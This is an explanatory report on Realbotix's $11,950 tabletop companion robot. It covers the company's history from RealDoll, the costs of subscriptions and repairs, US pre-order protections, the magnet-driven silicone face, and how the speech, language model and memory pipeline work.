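# Realbotix's tabletop humanoid robots: the 2026 US pre-order at $11,950

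## What did Realbotix put on sale, and who is behind it?

The Realbotix tabletop robot is a talking humanoid head on an armless torso, built to stand on a table and keep its owner company. Realbotix, a robot maker in Las Vegas, began taking reservations from US buyers in autumn 2026. Buyers choose one of four characters, Aria, Mila, Dave or Amar, and pay $11,950 plus a required monthly subscription. According to MATR's *US-Made Tabletop Humanoid Robots Now Available for Pre-Order for under $12,000* (2026), Realbotix will deliver only within the United States. It plans to show the robots in January 2027 at CES, a consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas, and to ship them in the second half of 2027. No customer has one yet, so nearly everything known about the robot comes from Realbotix.

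The robot is about 81 centimetres tall and weighs 11.3 kilograms, with silicone skin over the face and neck, according to GeekWeek's *ChatGPT dostał ludzką twarz. Za tego robota zapłacisz 237 tys. zł* (2026). Realbotix also offers a full-body version that does not walk and is around 183 or 196 centimetres tall, depending on the variant. The company left out the tabletop robot's lower half to keep its price below what consumers will probably have to pay for walking humanoids for some years, according to Thompson's *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000* (2026).

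Realbotix is selling a companion robot, a machine that people buy mainly for company and conversation. It talks using a language model, an AI system that has learned from very large amounts of text how to produce a fitting reply. GeekWeek reports that the robot will work with three familiar ones, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A companion also needs companion AI, which is software designed to keep up a personal relationship over many conversations, so it has to stay in character and remember what the user told it last week.

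Andrew Kiguel, the chief executive of Realbotix, deliberately separates the companion AI from the robot's body. In an interview with Koetsier (2026) in *Robots*, he compared the AI to a phone's SIM card, which the owner can move to a new device without losing the contacts. He wants people to reach the same "friend or caregiver" through a laptop, tablet, phone or robot, and he called the robot "just the interface". GeekWeek reports that Realbotix has promised digital counterparts of the four characters for 2027. If those arrive as described, the $11,950 buys a face and a physical presence for a companion that the owner could also talk to on a screen.

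GeekWeek lists 17 degrees of freedom for the tabletop robot and 39 for the full-body version. Each degree of freedom is one independent direction of movement, usually with its own motor, so a head that can both turn and nod has two.

### From Echo to Series 1

In August 2026, Realbotix announced in its quarterly results, *Realbotix Reports Financial Results for Q3-2026* (Realbotix, 2026), that it would unveil a new line, "tentatively" named Echo Generation 1, before the end of the year. It planned to sell the robots only online and directly to buyers, who would pay a deposit to reserve a place in the queue. It planned to produce them "at scale" in 2027.

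Realbotix launched Echo in October, presenting it as its new flagship, "designed for companionship, education, and wellness". The Palestinian press agency Safa covered the launch on 27 October in *روبوتات شبيهة بالبشر مصممة للرفقة* (2026), and GeekWeek had reported it in Polish by that evening. The technology magazine New Atlas published Thompson's report on the pre-orders on 4 November.

Realbotix had replaced the name Echo with Series 1 by about 6 November, roughly ten days after the first press reports. In a release headed *Realbotix Rebrands its Humanoid Robot Line to Realbotix Series 1*, the company said that it wanted its flagship robots under its own brand and that the change was "limited to the product name only". Most of the coverage uses the earlier name, and the "Echo Tabletop" in articles from those weeks is the tabletop robot in Series 1.

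### From RealDoll to a listed company

Realbotix grew out of RealDoll, a line of realistic life-size sex dolls that Matt McMullen created more than 25 years ago. The dolls became well known enough for one to feature in the 2007 Ryan Gosling film *Lars and the Real Girl*. Kiguel told Mitchell (2026), in *Realbotix makes transition from novelty to embodied AI*, that McMullen later began adding mechanics and AI to the dolls.

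One product of that work was Harmony, a talking robotic head with companion AI. *Living with Harmony*, a 2019 book chapter by Coursey, McMullen and colleagues, describes it. Harmony is the tabletop robot's clearest predecessor. It combined a lifelike moving face with software meant to get to know its owner, and it carried the Realbotix name years before the company took its current form.

The name Realbotix at first belonged to only one part of McMullen's business. His holding company, Simulacra, owned Realbotix, Anthropomorphic Figure Dynamics, and Abyss Creations, the maker of RealDoll. Tokens.com, a Toronto cryptocurrency company run by Kiguel and already listed on the stock market, bought all three. Kiguel told Mitchell that McMullen needed capital, which Kiguel had.

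April 2024 is the better-supported date for the purchase. PrivSource's *Tokens.com Acquires Simulacra Corporation (AI & Humanoid Robotics Business)* (2024) reports that the two sides signed on 4 April and expected to close around 16 April, and The Logic, a Canadian business publication, also put the acquisition in April. Mitchell, however, dates it to July 2024.

Tokens.com paid for Simulacra mainly with 75 million of its own shares, in a deal that The Logic valued at $16.7 million. According to *Tokens.com Closes Acquisition of Simulacra Corporation*, the buyer expected to have just under 196 million shares outstanding afterwards, so the 75 million came to about 38% of the total. Simulacra's former owners, McMullen's side of the deal, therefore became large shareholders in the business that now sells both the dolls and the tabletop robot.

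The parent then took its new subsidiary's name. In 2024 it announced a corporate website under the Realbotix name, while it was still legally Tokens.com Corp. and waiting for shareholders to approve the change. It still held cryptocurrencies and several crypto-related web domains at the time, and it was still winding down the last of its crypto business in summer 2026. The parent's Toronto origin helps explain why GeekWeek calls Realbotix a Canadian firm. Its shares trade on the TSX Venture Exchange, a Canadian market for small companies, but Realbotix describes itself as US-based and builds its robots in Nevada.

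### One owner, two subsidiaries

Realbotix Corp., the listed parent, is a holding company with no operations of its own. It owns Realbotix LLC, which makes the tabletop robot, and Intima LLC, which sells adult products and holds 86% of RealDoll. Kiguel runs both the parent and Realbotix LLC. *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries* (Fullerton, 2026) reports that Sue Ennis has run Intima since March 2026 and that McMullen has moved to a less public role there as chief creative officer.

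In a July 2026 release, *Realbotix Corp. Provides Corporate Structure and Operations Update*, Realbotix said that its two subsidiaries share no employees, products, inventory, manufacturing resources or technology. It added that no RealDoll staff, contractors or "blueprints" help design or build Realbotix LLC's robots. The company said Realbotix LLC had about 25 employees, all recruited in the previous two years, and did not design or sell adult products. It also threatened legal action against media outlets that, in its view, had published false information about it.

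A shared past doesn't refute those claims about how the two businesses run today, but it does make the separation look more recent and less complete than the wording suggests. When Realbotix appointed Susan Pirzchalski head of robotics, for example, it wrote that she had contributed to its robotics architecture "for several years" before joining full-time. She was also one of McMullen's co-authors on the 2019 Harmony chapter. A recent full-time hire can truthfully count as "recruited in the last two years" and still bring along much of what the older business learned.

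McMullen's position has been unclear. In February, Realbotix named Eric Olsen chief operating officer of Realbotix LLC and announced that McMullen would become chief creative officer (*Realbotix appoints Olsen as COO*, 2026). The timing suggests a reshuffle inside the robot business, but Fullerton places the job at Intima. Both could be true if McMullen moved from the robot business to Intima that winter. In that case, the clear division of staff was only a few months old when the company described it in July.

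The patents suggest that both product lines came from the same workshop. Mitchell lists three that the company holds on its facial technology, including one for a doll head with magnetically adjustable contours. "No shared technology" is easier to believe if it means that two teams now work in separate buildings on designs that have diverged, since it can hardly mean that the two lines have separate origins.

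Even so, the designs are similar. Fullerton describes the next RealDolls as having robotic heads that talk, blink and turn, and an AI personality that the owner can also reach through an app. Kiguel describes much the same arrangement for his robots. The similarity doesn't prove any sharing, since using one AI character across several devices is an obvious idea in the industry.

The subsidiaries are linked more by money than by shared staff or designs. In its August results, Realbotix Corp. attributed part of a fall in group revenue to a repositioning of Intima while it directed resources to Realbotix LLC, which had historically accounted for under 5% of the group's revenue and 65% of its operating costs. Realbotix Corp. plans to loosen this financial link as well. Under a deal it announced in February 2026, Realbotix LLC would merge with Onconetix, a Nasdaq-listed company, so that the robot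 and adult businesses could trade separately on the stock market. Realbotix Corp. would keep a majority of the merged company's shares. In August it expected to complete the merger in the last quarter of 2026.

### From hotel lobbies to living rooms

Until this autumn Realbotix had pitched its robots chiefly to businesses, though it was also courting personal buyers when it opened a new ordering website in December 2024. In January 2026 the German technology site heise online covered the company at CES and reported that the robots were meant for trade fairs and hotels. A month later Mitchell said the company aimed its business-to-business sales at hospitality, casinos and retail, and left direct sales to consumers to the adult side.

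Kiguel argued that a 24-hour hotel concierge desk needs three shifts of staff, with each person costing $75,000 a year, while Realbotix could supply a $40,000 robot that works around the clock. A hotel manager can check those costs, but it's unclear whether guests would accept a robot in place of a person.

The July statement described the subsidiary Realbotix LLC as the "commercial and enterprise" business and the subsidiary Intima as the "direct-to-consumer" one. But in its August results, Realbotix announced that Realbotix LLC's next robots would have "a direct-to-consumer focus".

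Kiguel gave his reason in those results. He said two years of demonstration projects had shown that lifelike robots have a place in service work, but the projects had "consumed resources and relied on more customized builds". He wanted a line that would cost less, be easier to manufacture and have a standard ordering process. His explanation is believable. Realbotix's recent customers included a large telecoms company, some seniors' residences, a school project and a television show. A team of about 20 people can't build something different for each of them and also lower the price, and four fixed characters on a standard torso are much easier to build repeatedly.

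Realbotix has changed how it sells its robots more than whom it sells them to. Kiguel told Koetsier in November that he was seeing "equal levels of interest" from several groups, naming schools, families caring for a parent with dementia, and companies that want to draw a crowd to their conference stand. He still described the robots as receptionists and hosts that can run day and night from a wall socket.

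Private households, however, have no concierge's wages to save, so the old sales argument does not apply to them. For these buyers, a tabletop robot has to be worth its price as company, and MATR reports that Kiguel now presents it as a response to loneliness. This also makes Realbotix LLC's business more like that of its sister firm, Intima. In July the company described Intima's field as "adult wellness and companionship", and by October it was selling Echo for companionship, education and wellness. Both subsidiaries now sell artificial company directly to individuals, and the main remaining difference between their products is sex. Kiguel told Mitchell that Realbotix robots "are not capable of physical intimacy".

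## What does a buyer pay, and what does the reservation fee secure?

A buyer pays Realbotix $199 to reserve a tabletop robot, $11,950 for the robot itself, and a monthly subscription for as long as it is in use. The subscription costs between $19.99 and $199 a month, according to MATR, and gives the owner between 10 and 100 hours of conversation, along with ways to customise the AI. GeekWeek calls it the Robot Configuration App. The robot's conversational AI doesn't work without a paid plan, as RT en Español's *Lanzan robots hiperrealistas con IA que 'leen' tus emociones (VIDEO)* (2026) explains.

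MATR's figures most likely mean that $19.99 buys 10 hours and $199 buys 100, perhaps with other plans in between. Over a 30-day month, that comes to 20 minutes a day on the cheapest plan and 3 hours 20 minutes on the most expensive. Someone who talked to the robot for two hours a day would use up the cheapest plan in five days.

How long the allowance lasts depends on how Realbotix counts an hour. A companion robot spends much of its time waiting for someone to speak, so the allowance would run out far sooner if Realbotix counted all the time the robot is on, rather than only the time it spends in conversation. Buyers also need to know whether unused hours carry over and what the robot can still do once the hours run out.

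According to an FAQ Realbotix wrote before June 2025 for its earlier robots, customers could connect their own language model, even one running on a computer at home. They still needed the company's controller app, at $200 a month, to operate the robot. If Realbotix keeps that arrangement, owners who use their own ChatGPT account will still have to pay for the subscription.

### Three years of ownership

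These totals assume that an owner keeps the robot for three years, uses every hour included in the plan and sees no price rise. The cheapest plan adds $720 to the price of the robot, for a total of about $12,670, or about $35 for each of its 360 hours of talk. The most expensive plan adds $7,164, for a total of $19,114, or $5.31 an hour for 3,600 hours.

Realbotix charges about $2 an hour on both plans. The top plan works out cheaper per hour only because it spreads the $11,950 over ten times as many hours, and the owner saves only by using them. Someone who pays for 100 hours a month and talks for 50 pays $10.62 for each hour used. After five years on the top plan, the owner has paid $11,940 in monthly fees, $10 less than the price of the robot.

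The AI can be much cheaper without the robot. Kiguel told Koetsier that Realbotix can give a student a digital version of a robot as a tutor for $5 a month. Three years would cost $180, though Realbotix may charge more for a digital companion than for a tutor.

### Tax, repairs and cameras

Most US buyers will owe sales tax as well. An 8% tax would add $956, though a buyer in Oregon or Montana would pay none. Shipping may also cost extra, as it does in RobotShop's listing for a similar robot, *Realbotix B-Series Robotic AI Enabled Bust*.

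Repairs could cost more than the cheapest subscription. For its earlier robots, Realbotix gave a 12-month limited warranty on motors and other hardware but paid the shipping and travel costs of repairs for only the first six months. After a year, the owner was responsible for repairs, parts and shipping. The company also sold a maintenance plan for busts at $1,200 a year. Realbotix's *AI-Enabled Robots* still advertised an optional maintenance subscription in April 2026. A tabletop buyer who took the $1,200 plan for the second and third years would pay $2,400 more, raising the three-year totals to about $15,070 and $21,514.

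It isn't clear how much protection that plan gave. In one part of the FAQ, Realbotix promised to cover all repair costs for busts on the plan. In another, it listed only software updates, customer support and help with minor problems once the warranty had ended. The difference matters because the company warned that small motors in the head may need replacing from time to time. To avoid downtime, it offered customers a spare head at a "discounted" $8,000, about two-thirds of the price of a tabletop robot.

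The biggest unknown is the price of Vinci, the optional camera system for recognising people, following their gaze and reading emotional cues. RT en Español quotes a claim from Realbotix's website that every unit recognises its owner's face and senses how the owner feels, but GeekWeek lists those abilities under Vinci, which it describes as an additional system. A buyer could easily assume that the $11,950 covers these features when it may not.

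Realbotix previously priced a face-tracking and vision system at about $25,000 in its FAQ, more than twice the price of the tabletop robot. Facial recognition still cost extra in January 2026, according to heise online's *Realbotix*. Vinci is probably far cheaper, since the company can hardly expect many people to pay $25,000 for an accessory to an $11,950 robot. Buyers who want a robot that recognizes them may want to get a price for that feature in writing before reserving one.

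### Have prices fallen?

The $11,950 tabletop robot should be compared with Realbotix's earlier busts, which always cost far less than $200,000. Koetsier presents both new models as "a major reduction from previous models costing around $200,000", but that comparison makes sense only for the full-body version, at $49,950.

Press reports from CES in January 2025 gave the price of a bust as $10,000. This appears to be right, since Realbotix's home page, *Robots for human interaction*, advertised busts from $10,000 that April. By CES 2026 the starting price had doubled to $20,000, according to heise online, and Mitchell gave the same figure for a torso a month later. RobotShop was selling the B-Series bust, which has as many degrees of freedom as the tabletop robot and weighs about the same, for $15,000 in August 2026.

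| Date | Bust, torso or tabletop robot | Full-body robot |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | from $10,000 | from $175,000 |
| January 2026 | from $20,000 | from $95,000 |
| February 2026 | from $20,000 | up to $125,000 |
| August 2026 | $15,000 | no figure |
| October–November 2026 | $11,950 | $59,950 or $49,950 |

The tabletop robot is therefore about 40% cheaper than the busts of early 2026 and about 20% more expensive than the advertised minimum of early 2025. Both percentages are approximate because the machines aren't identical and customers may not have paid the advertised minimum. RobotShop's price also covers tariffs and may include a retailer's margin, which Realbotix avoids by selling directly. Still, the $11,950 price reverses most of a recent increase.

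Realbotix charged about $200 a month for its earlier robots, and Mitchell reported a $199 enterprise subscription in February 2026. The $19.99 monthly plan cuts that by 90% for people who talk to the robot for 20 minutes a day, but heavy users will pay as much as before.

The full-body price has dropped by about two-thirds since April 2025, although buyers get a less capable robot. The earlier flagship had a motorised base that its owner could steer, but Koetsier reports that Realbotix is giving up motorised mobility for now. Mitchell counted 44 degrees of freedom in the older model, compared with 39 in the new one.

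The size of the drop depends on which current price is right. GeekWeek, MATR and RT en Español gave $59,950 between 27 October and 12 November, while Koetsier gave $49,950 on 23 November. Realbotix may have cut the price in between, or one of the figures may be wrong. MATR described the $59,950 as "projected", so it may never have been final. All four gave $11,950 for the tabletop robot.

### What the $199 holds

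The $199 reservation fee holds a place in line for one of the 225 tabletop robots Realbotix plans to make in its first run. Thompson and MATR call the payment a reservation fee, and RT en Español calls it a deposit. Buyers generally expect a deposit to come off the price but may not expect that of a fee. Neither MATR nor RT en Español reports whether the $199 counts towards the $11,950 or whether Realbotix refunds it to buyers who cancel. If the fee doesn't count towards the price, each of the three-year totals rises by $199.

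Other companies handle these payments in different ways. The robot maker 1X takes a $200 deposit for its home robot NEO and refunds it in full on request, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. Quilt, which makes home heat pumps, states in its *Reservation Agreement* that a reservation "does not create a contract for sale". Shortly before production, Quilt sends the customer a final price with estimates of tax and delivery. If the customer signs, the deposit goes towards the price and is no longer refundable.

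Chefee (2024), which sells a robotic chef for home kitchens, has the least generous of these arrangements. Its reservation payment covers the company's processing costs and "is not a deposit" on the product. The company also guarantees nothing about unreleased models or features until the customer converts the reservation into a purchase. A $199 payment to Realbotix could work in any of these ways, so a buyer needs to read the terms at checkout and save a copy.

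The due date of the balance matters more than what happens to the $199, because the balance is much larger. For its earlier robots, Realbotix took 50% of the price when the customer confirmed the order and the rest on delivery, after four to six months of production. On the same terms, a tabletop buyer would pay $5,975 months before receiving the robot. MATR reports that Realbotix expects "order fulfillment" early in 2027, well before shipping starts in the second half of the year. This may mean that the company will turn reservations into firm orders, and ask for a larger payment, in the first months of 2027.

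A buyer should also ask whether the reservation fixes the price. If the full-body price did change by $10,000 within a month of launch, Realbotix could raise or lower the tabletop price too.

### If the robot ships late

The main federal protection for pre-order buyers is the Mail, Internet, or Telephone Order Merchandise Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. A seller who advertises a shipping date must have a reasonable basis for it at the time, and a seller who gives no date must reasonably expect to ship within 30 days. Realbotix may therefore sell a robot a year ahead if it states the wait clearly and has good grounds for its estimate. If it advertises the second half of 2027, the natural deadline is 31 December 2027.

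A seller who will miss the shipping date must tell the buyer and offer a choice between waiting and cancelling for a full refund. If the new date is no more than 30 days after the original, the seller may treat silence as agreement to wait. For a longer or open-ended delay, the seller must get the buyer's express consent or cancel the order and refund the money, unless the goods ship within 30 days of the original date. For most forms of payment, the seller must send the refund within seven working days.

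These rules apply to orders, and a reservation may not be one. Under the FTC's rule, the seller's time to ship starts when it has received a correct full or partial payment and all the information it needs to process and ship the goods. If the $199 is the first instalment on a chosen character at a stated price, and Realbotix will bill the rest later, the reservation looks very much like an order with partial payment. If it works like Quilt's reservation, where the buyer decides later whether to sign a purchase agreement, the time to ship probably starts with that agreement.

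The legal treatment of the payment depends on the terms of the deal, not on whether it is called a "reservation fee". Even if the payment were a true reservation, the FTC could still use its general powers to act against Realbotix for advertising a date deceptively.

A buyer who has paid only the $199 has little to lose either way. The rule matters much more once Realbotix has taken half the price, and by then the buyer would almost certainly have placed an order. But the rule only gives the buyer a right to a refund. It doesn't require the seller to keep the money in a separate account, so the refund depends on Realbotix still being able to pay it.

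## How does the robot move its face and hold a conversation?

The tabletop robot sends its owner's words through a series of speech and language programs, then plays the reply through a speaker while small motors move its silicone face. Its mechanical head closely resembles one Realbotix already sells.

### The body

In the introduction to his interview with Kiguel, Koetsier counts 18 servos, which are motors that turn to a set position and hold it. That is one more than the tabletop robot's 17 degrees of freedom, but both numbers could be right because two motors can drive one movement. Koetsier may also have been describing another model.

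The older B-Series bust has 17 motors and is 16 inches tall, or 24 inches on its base, according to RobotShop. The tabletop robot is 32 inches tall, about eight inches taller than the bust on its base, but it is no heavier and has no more ways to move. Realbotix probably put the existing mechanism into a taller torso, though it may have designed a new head that happens to match the old one.

If so, most of the new features are in what surrounds the head. B-Series buyers can pick a ready-made face or commission their own, and Realbotix designed the bust to be extendable into a full-body robot later. Tabletop buyers get a finished character instead. Reusing the head may benefit them, since Realbotix has had time to find its weak points. They can also learn a lot about the new robot from videos of earlier ones.

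PC Gamer's *If you're trying to convince me your 'companionship' robot is 'lifelike'* criticizes those videos for "odd, jerky gestures" and for showing a robot that took twice as long as a person to brush back its hair. These complaints are mainly about arms and hands, which the tabletop robot doesn't have, so it avoids some of the least convincing movements of Realbotix's robots.

Buyers may want to check whether the tabletop robot has a battery, because it would need one to keep talking while being carried between rooms. The B-Series bust runs only from a wall socket. Kiguel told Koetsier that his robots have a ten-hour battery, but he was contrasting them with walking humanoids and didn't mention the tabletop model specifically.

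The full-body version weighs up to 88 pounds, and Safa reports that all 39 of its degrees of freedom are in the upper body. If it has the same head as the tabletop robot, the other 22 move its arms, hands and torso. Kiguel says it doesn't walk because walking robots run for only half an hour to an hour on a charge and aren't safe around people. Koetsier calls the new platform "wheeled" in the interview but also reports that Realbotix is giving up motorised mobility, so the robot probably has a wheeled base that somebody has to push.

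The Realbotix robot has 17 degrees of freedom, compared with 32 in Ameca Desktop, a head-and-shoulders robot from Engineered Arts. Ameca has 5 in the neck and 27 that move the eyes, lips and other parts of the face, so its face alone has ten more than the whole Realbotix robot. Extra motors allow finer combinations of movement, such as a smile that also tightens the lower eyelids, but they add cost and parts that can fail. Engineered Arts builds Ameca for laboratories and visitor attractions, which have technicians. Homes don't, so a simpler face is a sensible choice for Realbotix, though it limits the robot's range of expressions.

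### How magnets make a smile

Many animatronic faces move using cables or rods that pull the skin from behind. Realbotix has a patented alternative that uses magnets. McMullen and Pirzchalski (2022), in *Interchangeable face having magnetically adjustable facial contour and integral eyelids*, describe a soft silicone mask that fits over a hard plastic skull. Small magnets inside the mask each face a matching magnet on the skull. Some of the skull's magnets are fixed and hold the mask in place, while others sit in slots where motors can slide them.

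To make the robot smile, the control software turns a motor behind each cheek. The motor pushes a linkage that slides a magnet along a slot beside the mouth, and a matching magnet in the silicone skin follows it. This stretches the skin and raises the corner of the mouth. Moving the magnet the other way produces a frown. The skin may also wrinkle around the eyes and on the forehead, which the inventors consider an advantage because real faces do the same.

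The thickness of the silicone affects how the face looks and moves. McMullen and Pirzchalski suggest an average of a quarter to half an inch in some versions, with the cheeks thicker than the forehead, roughly as in a person. A thick mask looks and feels more like flesh, but it needs more force to move and spreads the motion of one magnet over a wider area. Small movements show more clearly through a thin mask, but the machinery underneath can show too.

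The eyelids were a harder problem, because lids attached to the mechanical eyeball leave a visible gap where they meet the face. McMullen and Pirzchalski made the lids part of the mask, so the skin runs unbroken from forehead to lashes. A curved plastic shell inside each lid holds the lid's shape, and magnets connect the shell to a thin arm. A motor swings the arm down over the eyeball to make the robot blink. Each lid has its own arm, so the robot can also wink.

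The eyes turn from side to side and up and down on a gimbal, a frame with two crossed pivots. A linkage joins the eyes so that they look left or right together. The jaw has its own motor. A rough count of the moving parts in the patent gives nine motors: two for the direction of the eyes, two for the lids, two for the corners of the mouth, two for the brow and one for the jaw. On a head with 17 motors, that would leave eight for the neck, the lips and anything else. Realbotix may divide them differently in the tabletop robot, since a patent describes several possible designs and the product need not match any of them exactly.

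Even with good mechanics, a robot has to time its expressions well. Columbia University's Creative Machines Lab built Emo, a robot head that watches a person's face, predicts a smile and begins its own before the person's is fully formed. Columbia Engineering's *A robot named ‘Emo’ can out-smile you by 840 milliseconds* explains that a smile at the wrong moment makes people notice that it is artificial. A robot that waits to recognise a smile before moving its motors will always be late. Realbotix has announced no similar prediction feature for the tabletop robot, so the robot's expressions will probably match its own speech better than they mirror the owner's face.

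### What the three patents protect

Mitchell lists three facial patents, which cover the interchangeable face, an eyeball with a camera inside, and the magnetic contours. McMullen obtained the patent on magnetic contours in November 2014, well before the Realbotix robots existed. The patent on the interchangeable face followed in February 2022.

Kiguel described the interchangeable face to Mitchell as a "face-removal system". A technician can remove a damaged face without cutting the skin. An owner can also give the same robot a new character by changing its face and wig and pressing a button to load another personality. The PC Gamer columnist was baffled that Realbotix pulled a robot's face off in a video meant to show how lifelike it was.

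The legal protection is narrower than Kiguel's phrase suggests. A patent's claims define what competitors may not copy, and every claim in Realbotix's 2022 patent includes an eyelid that is part of the mask and connects magnetically to the arm that moves it. A removable face with a different kind of eyelid would probably fall outside those claims, though it might still infringe the 2014 patent on magnetic contours.

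It isn't clear how much of this a tabletop owner will be able to use. If the mask comes off as it does in the patent, replacing a torn face should be easy, and Realbotix could also sell Mila's face to Aria owners. Press reports on the launch mention neither possibility.

The camera eye has a clear pupil with a small camera behind it. The camera's cable runs out through a hollow tube at the back of the eyeball, so the eye can turn freely. A copy of the company's website archived in April 2025 already advertised Realbotix robots with "micro cameras" in their irises. In the new line, the camera matters mainly to buyers of Vinci.

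### One exchange, from question to answer

Suppose an owner asks the robot, "Do you remember what I'm doing on Thursday?" The software needs about five steps to answer. *Reachy Mini Desktop Robot Gets All-local, Conversational AI* (Papp, 2026) describes the first four for a much cheaper, limbless desktop robot from the AI company Hugging Face. The design is common, and Realbotix's tabletop robot very probably uses some version of it.

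First, a small program performs voice activity detection, which separates speech from other sound in the microphone audio. Its hardest task is recognising when the owner has finished speaking. People pause mid-sentence, so the program has to wait long enough to avoid interrupting them, but not so long that the robot seems slow.

Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. It can start while the owner is still talking, so that only the last word or two remain to transcribe at the end. Background noise can cause mistakes, which then affect the reply. If the software writes "Tuesday" when the owner said "Thursday", the language model gives a fluent answer to the wrong question.

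The language model receives the text, instructions about the character it is playing, and whatever the system has stored about the owner. It writes a reply a few letters or words at a time, so the rest of the chain can start on the first phrase while the model is still writing the second.

Speech synthesis turns the text into a voice. Each of the four characters has a different one.

Finally, the face has to match the voice. Speech software can supply a timed list of visemes, the mouth shapes that go with particular sounds. There are fewer shapes than sounds because some sounds look alike, such as "p", "b" and "m", which all begin with closed lips. For each shape, the robot's controller looks up a set of motor positions, such as jaw half open and lips forward, and moves the motors when that sound plays. Motors and silicone take time to move, so the controller has to send each command slightly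 early or delay the audio. In April 2026, Realbotix was relying on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, for lip-sync.

Because the steps are separate, a developer can replace one without rebuilding the others. Papp gives the example of running a leading language model in the cloud and everything else at home. Hugging Face's demonstration runs entirely on local hardware, with a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and even smaller models for the speech steps. It also lets the user interrupt the robot. The microphone picks up the robot's voice too, which makes interruptions harder to handle, because the software must tell the two voices apart before it stops the robot's speech and mouth.

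A newer type of model takes in sound and produces sound without text in between. It can be faster and can pick up a speaker's tone, which a transcript loses. But a robot with a moving mouth then also needs separate software to work out the mouth shapes from the finished audio.

### Can it reply within a second?

Safa reports that Realbotix claims a response time of under one second. People take about 0.2 seconds on average to answer yes-or-no questions, according to a study of ten languages by Tanya Stivers and colleagues, *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009). A robot that reliably answered within a second would still be pleasant to talk to.

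The table gives an illustrative breakdown, in seconds, of the delay between the end of the owner's speech and the robot's first word. One column is for a language model in the cloud, and the other is for a small model on a good home computer.

| Step | Cloud model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to be sure the owner has finished | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Completing the transcript | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Writing the first phrase of the reply | 0.6 | 0.3 |
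| Producing the first sound | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Network, audio and motor delays | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **1.7** | **1.3** |

The half-second wait is the default in OpenAI's service for live voice applications. The speech company ElevenLabs advertises that its fastest model produces the first sound in about 0.075 seconds, before network delays, so 0.2 seconds is a cautious figure. The other entries are round numbers that assume the software works well. None of these figures was measured on a Realbotix robot.

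With these timings, both versions narrowly miss the target. But with a wait of 0.2 seconds, a transcript in 0.1, a first phrase in 0.3 and a first sound in 0.1, even the cloud version takes 0.9 seconds. The claim is therefore possible, but only if every step runs near its best on a good connection. The shorter wait also makes the robot more likely to interrupt. That is a drawback for a product that Kiguel recommends to families caring for a parent with dementia, since someone who searches for words needs more time to finish speaking.

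Whether the robot meets the claim also depends on how Realbotix measures the delay. If timing starts when the software decides that the owner has finished speaking, the total excludes the half-second wait. The local version then takes 0.8 seconds, which meets the claim, while the cloud version takes 1.2 seconds. Realbotix could also stop timing at a quick "hmm" or a nod, which the robot can produce before the language model has written anything. Such fillers are reasonable, and people use them too, but they don't make the answer arrive any sooner.

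The robot may be slow to reply, as some earlier voice assistants were. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that ChatGPT's original voice mode, which chained three separate models, took an average of 2.8 seconds to respond with one language model and 5.4 with a stronger one. The company's GPT-4o, which processed audio directly, cut the average to 0.32 seconds. The technology has improved since, but response time still depends heavily on the choice of model. Some models reason for many seconds before they answer, so an owner who connects the most capable model available may get the slowest replies.

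A local model avoids the trip to a distant server, but it runs on the owner's computer, and on an old laptop it could easily be slower than the cloud. Small models also tend to be worse at following a long conversation and staying in character. If Realbotix still uses Azure for the voice and lip movements, every reply will need the internet even with a local language model.

Kiguel cites the company's public appearances as evidence that its robots can converse. He told Koetsier that they talk to visitors at CES from opening to closing, and that one spent two weeks in Times Square. In February he had told Mitchell that Realbotix put its robots there for six days straight, so he may have been describing two different visits. Long sessions with strangers are a tougher test than a short prepared demonstration, and they suggest that the chain holds up, but they don't establish how long the pauses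 are. Anyone at CES in January could time the pauses by filming a few exchanges on a phone.

### Keeping the AI outside the robot

Like the SIM card to which Kiguel compares it, the AI is separate from the device. The robot supplies a face, a voice and perhaps a pair of eyes, while the character's instructions, its memories of the owner and the language model are elsewhere, so an owner could begin a conversation with Aria at the table and continue it on a train.

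Part of this already exists. In September 2025 the company launched a chatbot that lets visitors to its website talk aloud with a digital Aria (Realbotix, *Ask Aria Is Live*). The digital counterparts due in 2027 would also need to share one memory with the robot.

The arrangement suits a robot with a long life and an AI that changes quickly, because Realbotix can replace the language model without touching the motors. An owner whose robot is away for repair also still has the companion. But the robot depends on services its owner doesn't control. If a model provider withdraws a model or Realbotix closes its servers, the face will still work but the character may change or stop replying.

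Kiguel also told Koetsier that the AI has a long-term and a short-term memory, "just like a human does". Realbotix hasn't published the design. In most systems of this kind, the short-term memory is the recent part of the conversation, which the software sends to the language model again with every new sentence. The model keeps nothing between replies, so without that text it couldn't tell what "she" or "that one" referred to. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software eventually has to drop the oldest parts.

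For long-term memory, the software saves short notes after a conversation, for example that the owner's sister has an operation on Thursday. When the owner later mentions Thursday or the sister, the software searches the notes and adds the relevant ones to the text it sends to the model, so the reply sounds as if the robot remembered.

This explains the mistakes owners are likely to notice. The robot can forget something important because the software never saved it or the search failed to find it. It can also confidently repeat something false if the note was wrong, so a useful system lets the owner read and correct the notes. Because the notes are ordinary data separate from the model, the robot can keep them after a switch from ChatGPT to Claude, which is a large benefit for Kiguel's plan.

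According to Safa, Realbotix says that memories and conversation histories stay local, and GeekWeek reports that they remain on the robot or on paired equipment. Memories stored only on the robot would still have to be transferred to another device for the owner to use them away from home. Perhaps a paired phone will store them and share them with the robot over the home network, or the devices will exchange copies through the cloud. Realbotix will have to choose a method, and the choice also affects the owner's privacy.

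### Connecting ChatGPT, Claude or a model at home

Realbotix has its own language models, which it adapted for its robots from base models it doesn't name. Owners of its existing robots can connect a cloud model or a local model instead. With a cloud model, the robot's software sends the text of the conversation to a company such as OpenAI and receives the reply through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. With a local model, the software sends the text to a program such as LM Studio running on the owner's home computer.

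Both methods replace only the language step, so the robot still needs Realbotix's software to turn the reply into speech and facial movements. The company says that what works will depend on what the chosen model can do.

The robot probably won't know what its owner has told the ChatGPT app, because the API normally gives access to the model without the history and memories stored in the app. The robot would start with whatever notes Realbotix's own system holds.

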